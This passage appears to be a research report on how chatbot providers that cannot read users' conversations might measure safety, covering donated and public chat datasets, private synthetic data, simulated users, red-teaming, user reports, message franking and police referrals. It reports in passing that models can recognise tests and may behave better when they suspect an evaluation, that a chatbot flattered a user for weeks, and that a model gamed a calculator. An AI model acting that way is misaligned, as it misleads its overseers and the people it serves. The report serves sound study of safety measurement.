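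Researchers have also collected complete ChatGPT histories through requests under the GDPR, the European data-protection law that entitles people to a copy of their data (*Bowling with ChatGPT*, 2026). These conversations average nearly twice as many turns as those of the heaviest users in WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic used to set its thresholds. This wouldn't work for a sealed service, because the provider has no history to hand over.

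Donors also risk their privacy, because personal information can remain in conversations after researchers try to filter it out. Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) examined about 12,000 requests that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*. The site's researchers had tried to remove every conversation containing personal information before publishing the collection, but Yu's team still found at least a thousand sensitive passages. A company that asks for donated private chats should therefore store them as carefully as any other confidential record and not publish them.

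### Public collections

Public collections are free to download, and anyone can check results based on them. The two best known are LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from Chatbot Arena and a related demonstration site, recorded between April and August 2023. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), people came to Chatbot Arena mainly to test chatbots, so its conversations are shorter and include more edge cases. WildChat is closer to everyday use. Testers' trick questions may expose a failure, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

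WildChat has biases of its own. *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports that nearly 95% of its users appear in only one conversation. Researchers link conversations partly by network address, so they may count one person on different connections as several users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that heavy users are more dominant in WildChat than in a random sample of Microsoft's chatbot logs, and that nobody knows the users' ages or backgrounds. Both usage patterns can be true, since a few heavy users can produce a large share of the conversations while most people try the chatbot once.

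A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025, but much of the newer material is not really chat. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes caused by prompts with identical templates, apparently sent by programs doing jobs such as translation. Its analysis stopped at September 2024 to avoid most of these spikes.

A toxicity filter also makes this release less useful to safety teams. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports that the filter reduced it from about 4.8 million conversations to 3.2 million. That removes many of the harmful examples a safety classifier should learn from. It presumably also removes harmless conversations that the filter misjudged, which are the ones engineers most need to reduce false alarms.

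Newer collections are broader. *ShareChat* (2025) draws on several companies' chatbots and includes 95 languages. But all these collections consist of conversations that people posted or agreed to share, which makes them an odd substitute for conversations people chose to keep private.

OpenAI researchers repeated their forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations in place of recent ChatGPT traffic, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

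Those averages include some large errors. Sheahan and Carroll, who covered two more models, found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tool use or long tasks as for the others. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Such a collection can't show much about safeguards that weaken over hundreds of messages.

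WildChat prompts did reproduce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although people had written them before that model existed. The failure came from the model, and ordinary questions were enough to trigger it. A provider that couldn't read its users' conversations could have found it the same way, but would have been less likely to find a failure that depends on what those users ask in private.

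Public prompts can also be used to train safer models, but how much they help is unclear. No published study seems to have trained the same model with and without real users' prompts and compared its safety. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes part of its training mixture as "real safety data", but that part comes from WildJailbreak, whose prompts GPT-4 generated. The closest measurement is still from OpenAI's early moderation classifier, where real texts improved the detection of hate about twice as much as synthetic ones.

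### Artificial conversations modelled on private ones

A company can also generate artificial conversations that resemble the sealed ones. Because these start from what private users typed, they could reflect differences between the two services that ordinary chats and WildChat would miss. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating such data with differential privacy, says the aim is to preserve the overall trends of the original data.

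The early results were impressive. In 2024, Yu and colleagues treated 180,000 requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M as if they were private:

1. They trained a language model on the requests, adding noise so that no single request had much influence.
2. The model wrote a million artificial requests.
3. Software sorted these into 1,000 groups and made a noisy count of how many real requests resembled each group.
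4. The team picked artificial requests in the same proportions.

They then trained chatbots on different sets of requests and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of a chatbot trained on a public collection of language exercises. The chatbot trained on real requests won 68.9% of the comparisons. The one trained on artificial requests, with ε at about 6, won 67.8%, but only 62.7% when they did not match the proportions.

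Those comparisons measured how helpful the answers were, mostly on common requests. Safety work often depends on specific details, and newer research shows that artificial text made with privacy-preserving methods preserves these poorly. In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) invented a world of fictional creatures and generated about 200,000 texts about them. Each fact in the main test appeared in roughly 200 texts. The team used privacy-preserving methods to make artificial versions of the texts, trained a small language model on the results, and quizzed it. They did the same with recent news articles.

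| What the model was trained on | Correct answers, creatures | Correct answers, news |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1% | 14% |
| Original texts | 96% | 70% |
| Artificial texts, no privacy | 93% | 66% |
| Artificial texts, ε = 100 | 14% | 21% |
| Artificial texts, ε = 10 | 4% | 6% |

The artificial texts had lost most of the facts even at ε = 100, which guarantees almost no privacy. But they kept the style and subjects of the original creature texts. On a standard measure of similarity to the originals, which runs from 0 to 1, their score fell only from 0.83 without privacy to 0.73 at ε = 10.

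The team suspects that the cause is a step in private training that limits how much each example can change the model. Surprising words, such as names and numbers, would normally cause the largest changes, so the limit affects them most. A dangerous recipe is also a surprising combination of ordinary words, so an artificial version of the garlic conversation might still be about home-made presents but leave out the oil.

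A fact that appears in 200 of 200,000 texts is also far more common than the failures discussed earlier, some of which occur once in a million conversations. Differential privacy doesn't require such a heavy loss. By the earlier calculation, a report with ε = 1 could in principle include a pattern shared by about 19 people, so better methods might recover much of what current ones lose.

Another obstacle is that the training software in Yu and colleagues' method has to read the real requests, so someone has to store them. *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids showing the private text to the model that writes the artificial chats. The model writes a batch, and software on the private side scores how closely each chat resembles the real conversations and returns only a noisy score. The model gradually learns to write chats that score higher.

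Xu and colleagues tested this on WildChat by training GPT-2, a small, old language model, and measuring how often it predicted the next word or word fragment in real chats. It was right 51% of the time after training on 2,000 real conversations, and 33% after training on chats written by a model that had received no scores. Training on artificial chats made at ε = 1 raised accuracy to 45%, which closed about two-thirds of that gap. Removing the noise barely helped, so most of the remaining loss came from the method rather than the privacy protection. The method took about 41 hours of processing on one high-end chip, compared with 100 for an older method.

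But the private conversations have to stay available through 200 rounds of scoring, and Meta's enclave deletes each one as soon as it has answered. The text could instead stay on people's phones. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which each phone converts its owner's text into numbers and takes part in only two short exchanges. A phone contributes only if enough others hold similar texts. Two servers that don't share data add up the noisy contributions, and software turns the averages back into text. In Incognito Chat, the phone would have to do its part before the user closed the conversation.

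Bao and colleagues add a protection beyond differential privacy, designed to keep the output away from any text with fewer than 100 close neighbours. They also measure success only on the common texts, so a system could score perfectly while leaving out every rare one. Leaving out rare texts is good for privacy, and the output might be quite useful for checking that a new threshold doesn't block everyday questions, but it would be nearly useless for finding a failure that nobody expects. None of these experiments tested a safety filter, so even the output's usefulness for checking thresholds remains a plausible guess.

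### Simulated users and automated audits

A provider with no private text can have a language model play the user. This needs only computing time, and the simulated user can raise any subject and keep talking for as long as the test requires. The method suits tests of known risks, such as a user who keeps pushing after a refusal. However, language models are not very good at imitating how people talk to chatbots.

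*AutoSim* (2026) compared simulated and real users of a conversational search tool. The simulated users wrote polite requests averaging 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users. Given one real and one simulated message, a classifier could tell which was which about 88% of the time. Asking the model simulating the users to be brief, or showing it real examples to copy, didn't make its conversations much harder to identify, and only changing its weights closed the gap.

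Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people work through 165 tasks with an AI assistant and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated users gave consistently more favourable feedback, so a company that relied on their ratings would tend to overestimate its chatbot. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how realistically it simulated a person. Mixing simulators may help a little. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap across 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks, but pairs that behaved differently from each other came closer to real users than either simulator did alone.

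*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) compared synthetic conversations about mental health with public transcripts of online counselling. The synthetic ones put too much emphasis on diagnoses and the severity of depression and too little on people's lives and backgrounds, and their emotions were steadier. A real person might mention losing a job, make a joke, ask about bus times and then write something frightening. A filter tuned on synthetic conversations could come to rely on clinical language that this person never uses. Counselling transcripts are an imperfect comparison, though, since people may talk differently to a chatbot.

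These studies could detect the problem only because they had real people to compare with. A sealed service would need at least a small set of donated chats to check its simulated ones.

Automated audits go further by letting a model invent whole scenarios. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, creates long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception. Sheahan and Carroll compared its published results with their own ranking of models, which used 10,000 WildChat prompts and an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order.

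That is remarkable agreement between artificial scenarios and mostly mundane chats. It may mean that Petri's scenarios reflect something about everyday behaviour or, as Sheahan and Carroll suggest, that both methods largely measure general quality. Either way, a ranking shows which of two models is safer but not how often either one fails, which a provider needs to know when setting a threshold for a sealed service.

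Models can also recognise a test. OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, but at least 98.9% of conversations in each group of traditional tests. In tests for scheming, the model's private reasoning showed that it suspected a safety evaluation in 27% of cases, compared with 0.02% in real use. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, artificial conversations will make it look safer than it is. The researchers didn't include Petri in this comparison, but long invented scenarios could easily have the same problem.

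Realism is even harder to achieve when the chatbot uses tools, because the tools must be simulated too. OpenAI tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. One model generated the tools' responses, and another was used to distinguish the simulated sessions from the real ones. At first, the second model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 12% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. Most of those aids came from stored records, so a provider that kept no sessions would be limited to a simulator closer to the first version.

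### Hired attackers

Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a chatbot misbehave, is the substitute furthest from ordinary use. It also takes a lot of work. Anthropic's test of a single weapons filter, described earlier, took about 1,700 hours. But red-teaming can find failures too rare to appear in a sample of conversations. OpenAI says it still needs red-teaming for that reason, even with a million replayed conversations.

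Attackers' results are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will meet a failure, because the attackers went looking for it. This kind of selection matters even with real prompts. OpenAI's older tests use production conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, these tests got the direction of change right only seven times, about as often as guessing would, while the replay method got it right 12 times. In its system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI warns that error rates on such prompts are "not representative of average production traffic".

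A deliberately skewed sample can still give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate if the company records how it chose the conversations. The OpenAI team suggests using this method to study rare failures. For example, a company could inspect every long conversation but only 1% of the short ones, then count each failure in a short conversation a hundred times. The company can make this correction because it set the 1% itself, but it doesn't know how likely users are to donate their chats or choose a private mode.

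## What do user reports and account data reveal when content is hidden?

Messaging companies have already faced a problem similar to that of a chatbot provider without access to conversations. Under end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company has to find abuse in other ways. It can act on user reports and study metadata, which is information about an account or a message other than the content, such as the account's age and how many messages it sends.

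*Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) is the broadest comparison of these methods. Pfefferkorn sent a survey to 58 people at more than 50 companies in spring 2021 and analysed replies from 13 of them, at 11 companies and organisations. Their services ranged from WhatsApp, with 2 billion monthly users, to Lobste.rs, a discussion site with about 2,000. She asked which methods each service used and whether user reports, metadata or automated scanning of content was most useful for detecting each of 12 kinds of abuse.

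All 13 respondents said their services used reports, nine used metadata, and nine used scanning. For eight of the 12 kinds of abuse, the table shows how many respondents called each method the most useful. Rows don't add up to 13 because some respondents didn't know or didn't answer.

| Kind of abuse | User reports | Metadata | Scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and threats | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate speech | 6 | 1 | 1 |
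| Self-harm | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Phishing and malware | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Bots | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grooming and enticement of children | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Child sexual abuse images | 2 | 0 | 7 |

User reports ranked first for nine of the 12 kinds of abuse. Pfefferkorn concluded that encryption would mainly hurt the detection of child abuse images and would have much less effect on detecting most other abuse.

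The votes support that less strongly than they appear to. Three of the 13 services were tiny, and all three chose user reports as most useful for self-harm. Among the ten large services, reports beat scanning on self-harm by only three votes to two, and scanning won on phishing by four to three. The survey also didn't define "most useful", so one respondent may have been thinking of accuracy and another of volume. Pfefferkorn notes that other companies' public statements are hard to reconcile with her results. Pinterest, for example, credited automated systems with about two-thirds of its hate-speech removals in late 2020. The scanners of 2021 were also much worse at interpreting text than today's language models, so a provider that gives up scanning now probably loses more.

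### Messenger before and after encryption

Meta began encrypting Facebook Messenger by default in December 2023 and finished in summer 2024, which allows a rough check on Pfefferkorn's prediction. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) explains that US law doesn't require companies to look for child sexual abuse material, but they must report any they become aware of. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit. If a company can no longer scan messages, it should file fewer reports.

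| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 36.2 million | 20.5 million | 21.3 million |
| Incidents, with bundled reports separated | 36.2 million | 29.2 million | Not published |

Reports fell by 15.7 million in 2024, but 8.7 million of that fall came from a change in counting. In March, Meta began to bundle reports, so a viral image shared by thousands of people could produce one report instead of thousands. The remaining 7 million is the fall in incidents.

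In *Testimony of Yiota Souras* (2025), NCMEC's chief legal officer called encryption the most probable cause of the remaining fall. After adjusting for bundling, Facebook's reports were down by about 6.9 million, or about 39% of the 17.8 million it filed in 2023, according to NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024). Souras named two smaller causes. Meta had stopped reporting some images that broke its rules but not the law, which removed at most 200,000 reports, and Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss had each cut their reports by at least 20%, for reasons NCMEC couldn't explain.

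Meta (2026), in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, said that bundling "contributed significantly" to the drop. That is true of the raw total, but it doesn't explain the 6.9 million, which NCMEC calculated after allowing for bundling. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the 6.9 million is due to encryption. Facebook may have changed its detection in other ways that year, and Messenger was only partly encrypted until the summer, so a full year of encryption could have caused a larger drop. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* reports that referrals about abuse images fell by about 24% from the first half of 2024 to the second. The timing is consistent with an effect of encryption, but bundling started only in March, so it could also explain some of the fall, and NCMEC offers no definitive explanation.

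The 2025 total can't settle the matter because NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives no figure with the bundles separated. The 21.3 million can only be compared with 2024's 20.5 million, and the small rise is misleading. About 1.1 million of the reports came from Amazon, which had scanned data for training AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* says that people at Amazon reviewed those reports and found that 99.6% were false positives. Without the Amazon reports, the total would have been slightly lower than in 2024. Reports of adults enticing children online also rose by 158%, to 1.4 million, after a new law made reporting them compulsory. Meta says that an expansion of scanning on Instagram in mid-2025 produced a burst of duplicates.

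The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026) reports that Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child exploitation content in the first half of 2026 and found more than 97% of them proactively. That percentage leaves out everything Meta failed to find, so it wouldn't change if encryption hid a million images that nobody reported.

In Europe, companies lost permission to scan private messages rather than the ability. EU privacy law barred scanning from December 2020 until lawmakers passed a temporary exemption. In the meantime, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, but reports did not collapse again, at least in Germany. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reported in June that the federal police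 were still receiving more than 10,000 tips a month. Some companies may have kept scanning, or most German tips may have come from material the rule didn't cover, so the German figure doesn't reliably show what happens when scanning stops.

Together, these numbers make a large loss in the detection of abuse images very likely. They are weak evidence about other harms, because such images made up about 97% of CyberTipline reports in 2024. They are also counts of reports, not of children or crimes. Only 48% of the images companies submitted in 2025 were unique, so some of the lost reports would have contained copies of pictures NCMEC already had.

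The 39% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of detections a sealed chatbot would lose. Scanners find most abuse images by comparing them with fingerprints of known ones. Incognito Chat accepts only text, and its failures are mostly new sentences, for which no list of fingerprints exists.

That also limits what newer methods from messaging can contribute. *Privacy-preserving Moderation of Illegal Online Content* (Stockwell, Wake and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Alan Turing Institute's security centre CETaS, recommends that encrypted services test private set intersection. This technique checks whether a picture on a phone is on a server's list of illegal pictures, without revealing the list to the phone or the picture to the server. An enclave doesn't need it, because software inside can read the conversation and compare it with any list directly.

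### What account data can show

WhatsApp filed 1.4 million CyberTipline reports in 2023, although it had end-to-end encryption throughout the year. It can't scan messages on its servers, but users report messages to it, and profile and group pictures aren't encrypted in the same way. Facebook filed about 13 times as many reports that year, though many of them came from public posts.

Metadata can also identify suspicious accounts before anyone complains. Meta told Grassley that it combines dozens of signals, such as a teenager blocking an adult or someone repeatedly searching for certain terms. In 2025 these flagged more than 265 million Facebook accounts and 135 million Instagram accounts. Meta gives no error rate, but 400 million accounts can't all belong to predators. Meta can tolerate so many false alarms because the first consequence is mild. A flagged account becomes less able to find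 or contact teenagers, and Meta disables it automatically only if it shows several of the signals.

A chatbot provider could copy this by applying a stricter filter to suspicious accounts, as long as it knows which account is sending each request, which it usually does under zero data retention. The provider might identify the three hundred parcel fraudsters because their accounts all opened on the same day and paid with the same card, even if it had deleted their messages.

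Most of this metadata is unavailable in Incognito Chat. All nine of Pfefferkorn's respondents who used metadata relied on network addresses, account names and how often accounts acted. The relay and the anonymous credential hide addresses and names, and the only remaining check on activity rate is a daily limit on tokens. Eight of the nine also used an account's age, and eight used its history of abuse reports, but an anonymous request includes neither.

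Even if Meta kept account data, it would reveal less about chatbot use than about spam. A spammer has to contact strangers, so the pattern of messages is suspicious. But a poisoner and a crime novelist would both appear as one person exchanging twenty messages with one chatbot. Someone in distress may look the same. Only one of the nine services used metadata to detect self-harm.

### Who would report a chatbot?

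Most abuse in messaging is sent to a victim, who can report it. Someone who receives a threat has the text, recognizes the threat and wants it to stop, which is probably why user reports did so well against harassment in Pfefferkorn's survey. Recipients of child abuse images have often asked for them, and only two respondents thought user reports worked best against this material.

User reports should reveal annoying mistakes far better than they reveal misuse or harm that feels like help, because a chatbot conversation may involve nobody who has both the evidence and a reason to complain. A parent whose question about paracetamol is refused has both, but someone who has just obtained instructions for a bomb has every reason to keep quiet. A cook given unsafe advice about garlic in oil doesn't yet know there is anything to report. Allan Brooks, who was told for three weeks that his mathematics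 was revolutionary, had asked the chatbot for reassurance and received it.

A sealed chatbot has one safety advantage over an encrypted messenger. A classifier in the enclave can read every request and block bomb instructions without waiting for a user report, which WhatsApp's servers can't do for a message between two people. This is possible because the text leaves the user's device for a machine someone else owns. Knodel and Fábrega (2025) argue in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* that, for the same reason, enclaves provide less confidentiality than end-to-end encryption.

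Even for messaging, there is little evidence on how many people report harmful encounters. Pfefferkorn cites a 2021 survey by the child-safety group Thorn, in which most minors were confident they could use reporting tools, but fewer than half had used them to report a potentially harmful encounter. Some said no option in the reporting menu fitted what had happened. Of the CyberTipline's 21.3 million reports in 2025, about 170,000 (0.8%) came from the public, including 5,700 directly from victims. These figures understate what users contribute, because when a user complains to Instagram and Instagram passes the complaint on, it counts as a company's report.

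People also report things that turn out to be fine. Twitter ran a trial in three countries that let users report misinformation, and only about 10% of the reports were "actionable".

No chatbot company seems to have published the share of bad answers that its users report. The earlier estimate of 30 days to learn of a one-in-a-million failure was based on an assumed share of 1%. If the true share is 0.1%, the wait is 300 days.

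### Proving what the chatbot wrote

Stockwell and colleagues recommend judging moderation methods on how much private data they expose and how well they resist attack, as well as on accuracy. User reports expose little private data, because the user chooses one exchange to send and the rest stays hidden. Without further protection, though, they resist attack poorly, because a user could edit the answer before sending it, to embarrass the company or mislead its engineers. A few hundred invented complaints about refused chemistry questions might lead a provider to loosen the wrong filter. A provider without access to conversations has no copy of the exchange to check each complaint against.

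Messaging services solved this with message franking, which Facebook introduced in 2016 for encrypted Messenger chats. It works as follows:

1. The sender's app picks a random key *k* and computes a fingerprint of the key and the message *m* together, *c* = H(*k*, *m*). It puts *k* inside the encrypted message and attaches *c* to the outside.
2. The server can't work out the message from *c*. It uses a secret key of its own to compute a tag over *c*, the sender, the recipient and the time, and forwards everything.
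3. The recipient's app decrypts the message and computes the fingerprint again. If the result differs from *c*, the app discards the message, so a sender can't escape by attaching a false fingerprint.
4. To report the message, the recipient reveals *m* and *k* and returns *c* and the tag. The company recomputes both. If the recipient has changed a single word, the fingerprint no longer matches.

The company doesn't need to store anything between the second step and the fourth, and it learns nothing about messages that nobody reports.

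A chatbot version could be simpler, because attestation has already established which program wrote the answer. The enclave could compute a tag over the question, the answer and the version numbers of the model and filters, and send the tag to the phone with the answer. If the user reported the exchange, the phone would send back the text with its tag. Engineers could also use the version numbers to identify the exact model to test. Meta doesn't appear to have published such a scheme for Incognito Chat.

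Because the phone supplies the conversation history with every turn, someone with a modified app could insert text the chatbot never wrote. For example, a user might invent an earlier answer praising poisons and then report the chatbot's genuine reply to it. To prevent this, each earlier answer would need its own tag, which the enclave would check before continuing.

The designers would also have to decide who can verify a tag. Anyone can verify an ordinary digital signature, so a blackmailer who obtained a conversation could prove that it was real, though not who had typed it. It would be safer to use a secret key, as franking does, and keep it in a second enclave that only returns "genuine" or "not genuine".

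One exchange may not be enough to understand what went wrong. Meta's CyberTipline reports about text now include at least 30 messages so that investigators can see whether a child mentioned their age. Similarly, a chatbot's chilling monologue might be a mistake, or a playwright might have requested it ten messages earlier. The user could release more of the conversation, but would give up more privacy. Linking the tags in order would at least let a reviewer know when messages were missing.

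Even a perfect proof shows only that the model wrote the reported answer. A user can file a valid report after hours of deliberately coaxing a chatbot into saying something appalling, so reviewers still have to judge how likely the conversation was to happen without that effort.

### Tuning a filter on complaints

Suppose that the filter in the earlier example blocks whatever it flags, and that 1% of people whose requests it refuses complain, whether or not the refusal was right. (The rate is invented.)

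| What happened | Cases a day | Reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request refused | 10,000 | 100 |
| Harmful request refused | 900 | 9 |
| Harmful request answered | 100 | 0 |

The 100 genuine complaints are valuable because each includes text, unlike the counts that Meta receives from Scam Alert. A reviewer could read all 109 complaints in a day and discard the nine that aren't genuine. After three weeks the provider would have about 2,000 examples of wrong refusals, as many texts as OpenAI's team labelled in each round of training for its early moderation classifier. If a third of them concerned children's medicines, engineers could see that and correct that part of the filter.

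But the last row stays at zero whatever the filter does. If the provider loosened the filter until complaints halved, missed harm might rise from 100 conversations a day to 300, and the reports would show only the improvement. A provider that tuned on complaints alone would therefore tend to keep loosening its filter. It also needs a source of evidence for tightening the filter, such as hired attackers or tests with simulated users.

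User reports are also a poor measure of how often a filter is wrong. A hundred reports could mean 10,000 wrong refusals if users report 1% of them, or 100,000 if they report 0.1%. A company that also runs a chatbot whose conversations it can read could estimate the reporting rate by reviewing a sample of refusals there and checking how many of the wrong ones users had reported. The rate might well be lower on the service with hidden conversations, though, because reporting a refusal means giving up the privacy that people chose the service for.

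Changes over time are easier to interpret, as long as the reporting process stays the same. For example, bundling alone removed 8.7 million reports from the CyberTipline's total in one year. Similarly, if an app moved its report button from a menu to the bottom of every refusal, complaints could triple without any change in the filter.

Immediately after a refusal, a phone could instead prompt a small random share of users to say whether the refusal was a mistake and whether they would share the exchange. Unlike with spontaneous complaints, the provider would know roughly how many people had been asked. It would also hear from some users who wouldn't have looked for a report button, though still not from those who don't answer.

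Neither method works for harm that takes time to appear. Botulism usually sets in a day or more after the meal, and by then the cook has locked the phone and lost the session. The cook may remember that the chatbot recommended garlic in oil, but no longer has the text to send or the tag to prove it. The app could keep an encrypted copy for a week in case the user wants to report something, but that would leave a record on the phone, and some people use disappearing chats because somebody else looks at their phone.

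## Should providers keep conversations readable for the sake of safety?

A provider with logs could look up the dangerous recipe even after the cook had lost it. Some AI companies and governments want conversations kept readable because of advantages like this. Their opponents think safety measures can work without the provider reading anything. The dispute is partly about values, but it also depends on how much harm providers prevent by reading conversations, which supporters of access tend to take for granted.

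### Records, labels or neither

Anthropic made the most direct case for keeping text when it introduced its 30-day rule, arguing that some attacks become visible only across many requests. It has since described misuse it found between December 2025 and August 2026. According to WDBO, the culprits included spyware vendors and state-sponsored propaganda groups, and some users attempted research that could have led to biological weapons. These cases show that the threat is real, but they don't show how many Anthropic would have missed without records.

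OpenAI says that, for business customers, software can read the text and send the company only a label. Its April statement on community safety gives a good reason to want more for ordinary ChatGPT users. When software flags an account, trained reviewers read the surrounding conversation and look at the person's behaviour over time, because OpenAI accepts that automated systems may not fully capture "intent or nuance". The reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or ask for a deeper investigation. The two policies are consistent if businesses pose less risk than the public, but they give little reason to think labels would be enough for a private consumer chatbot.

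In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, the legal scholar Barczentewicz argues that safety measures should be built into the model and that every provider should offer confidential chats. A refusal inside the enclave where the model runs creates nothing that can leak. If the enclave could also send flagged conversations to reviewers, users couldn't know in advance which words would trigger a flag, because a classifier's output changes with phrasing, context and updates. Any text sent to reviewers would again be exposed to subpoenas, hackers and dishonest staff. Barczentewicz accepts that determined people will get around the model's refusals, but points out that they also get around classifiers.

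This argument is strong against exporting text but weak against exporting counts. Barczentewicz would allow advertising in an enclave if only constrained, aggregated signals came out, ideally with added noise. A count of refusals could be exported under the same conditions. He says little about calibration, or how a provider would keep a model's refusals accurate as people's uses change. Christakis and Swire, who take a milder view, find it "far from clear" that providers should have access to every prompt by default, but don't argue that every chat should be sealed.

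### The police argument

Sealed chats also prevent a provider from alerting the police. Christakis and Swire expect law-enforcement agencies and child-protection groups to object to this, as they have objected to encrypted messaging. The objection is somewhat stronger for chatbots, because the company's own product writes half of the conversation, while a messaging company only carries what its users write.

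Christakis and Swire reply that police already have more evidence than ever, including location records, device metadata and cloud backups. Their argument is stronger for solving crimes than for preventing them. Those records help once police have a suspect, but if someone has confided a plan only to a chatbot, police may have no reason to check the records.

The main loss to child protection from encrypted messaging has been the detection of abuse images. Incognito Chat accepts only text, so making its conversations unreadable would instead hide people who describe abuse or ask for help committing it. On 8 May 2026, five days before it announced Incognito Chat, Meta ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram's direct messages, saying that few people had used it. Some outside analysts suspected pressure from organisations such as the FBI and Interpol, which had warned that encryption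 would hide child abuse material.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a school. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) relays reporting by the Guardian that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence in June 2025. The company banned the account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, but did not inform the police.

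*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had decided the conversations did not meet its threshold for calling the police, an "imminent and credible risk" that someone else would be seriously hurt. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the shooter opened a second ChatGPT account despite the ban. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI wrote that it had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the banned account to police if it discovered the account today.

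British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, overruled them. The allegation is based on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that the province also asserts that one telephone call to the police could have prevented the tragedy. That is possible, but nobody can know what the police would have done, or whether their response would still have mattered eight months later.

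The case gives one important reason for access. In a sealed service, a classifier could have refused the shooter's requests, but no person would have received a flag and had the chance to call the police. A company also needs stored records to reconsider its past decisions. Osman (2026) reports that Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for referral to the police.

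But readable conversations didn't prevent the shooting. OpenAI had the warning and decided it wasn't serious enough. A provider can also keep a record without letting others learn from it. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that, according to the province's attorney general, the company had refused to share the shooter's conversations. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether OpenAI's decision about the warning was reasonable given what the reviewers saw.

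The obvious remedy is to refer more people, but that has a price. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent conversations, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Accounts referred to police | Future attackers among them | Other people referred |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 95 |
| 500 | 7 | 493 |
| 2,000 | 9 | 1,991 |

Moving from the strictest rule to the loosest would identify four more attackers and give the police the names of about 1,900 more people who would never have attacked anyone. Some would be novelists, and others angry or ill. Preventing four attacks might justify this, but the police would also have to find nine attackers among 2,000 names instead of five among 100.

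The Logic reported that Canadian ministers told OpenAI to change its procedures or face legislation. Geist, a Canadian law professor, argued for more transparency instead of more police reporting. Waldvogel and De Vynck write in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that OpenAI has declined to disclose how many users it has reported. Transparency would at least allow an informed choice of reporting threshold.

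### Monitoring as providers practise it

Estimates of the loss from sealing a service should reflect the monitoring that providers actually do, because the ability to read conversations prevents nothing by itself. Someone has to notice a danger, decide to act, and act effectively. Suppose, again with invented rates, that software flags 60% of 1,000 dangerous users, reviewers act on 30% of those, and the action works 40% of the time. Monitoring then prevents 72 cases, so the loss from sealing the service is those 72 plus any others that better monitoring might have prevented later.

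Monitoring can fail badly even when a provider can read the conversations, as it did at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access to the platforms on which contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from these platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags. Anthropic overlooked the platforms in its first risk report, in February 2026.

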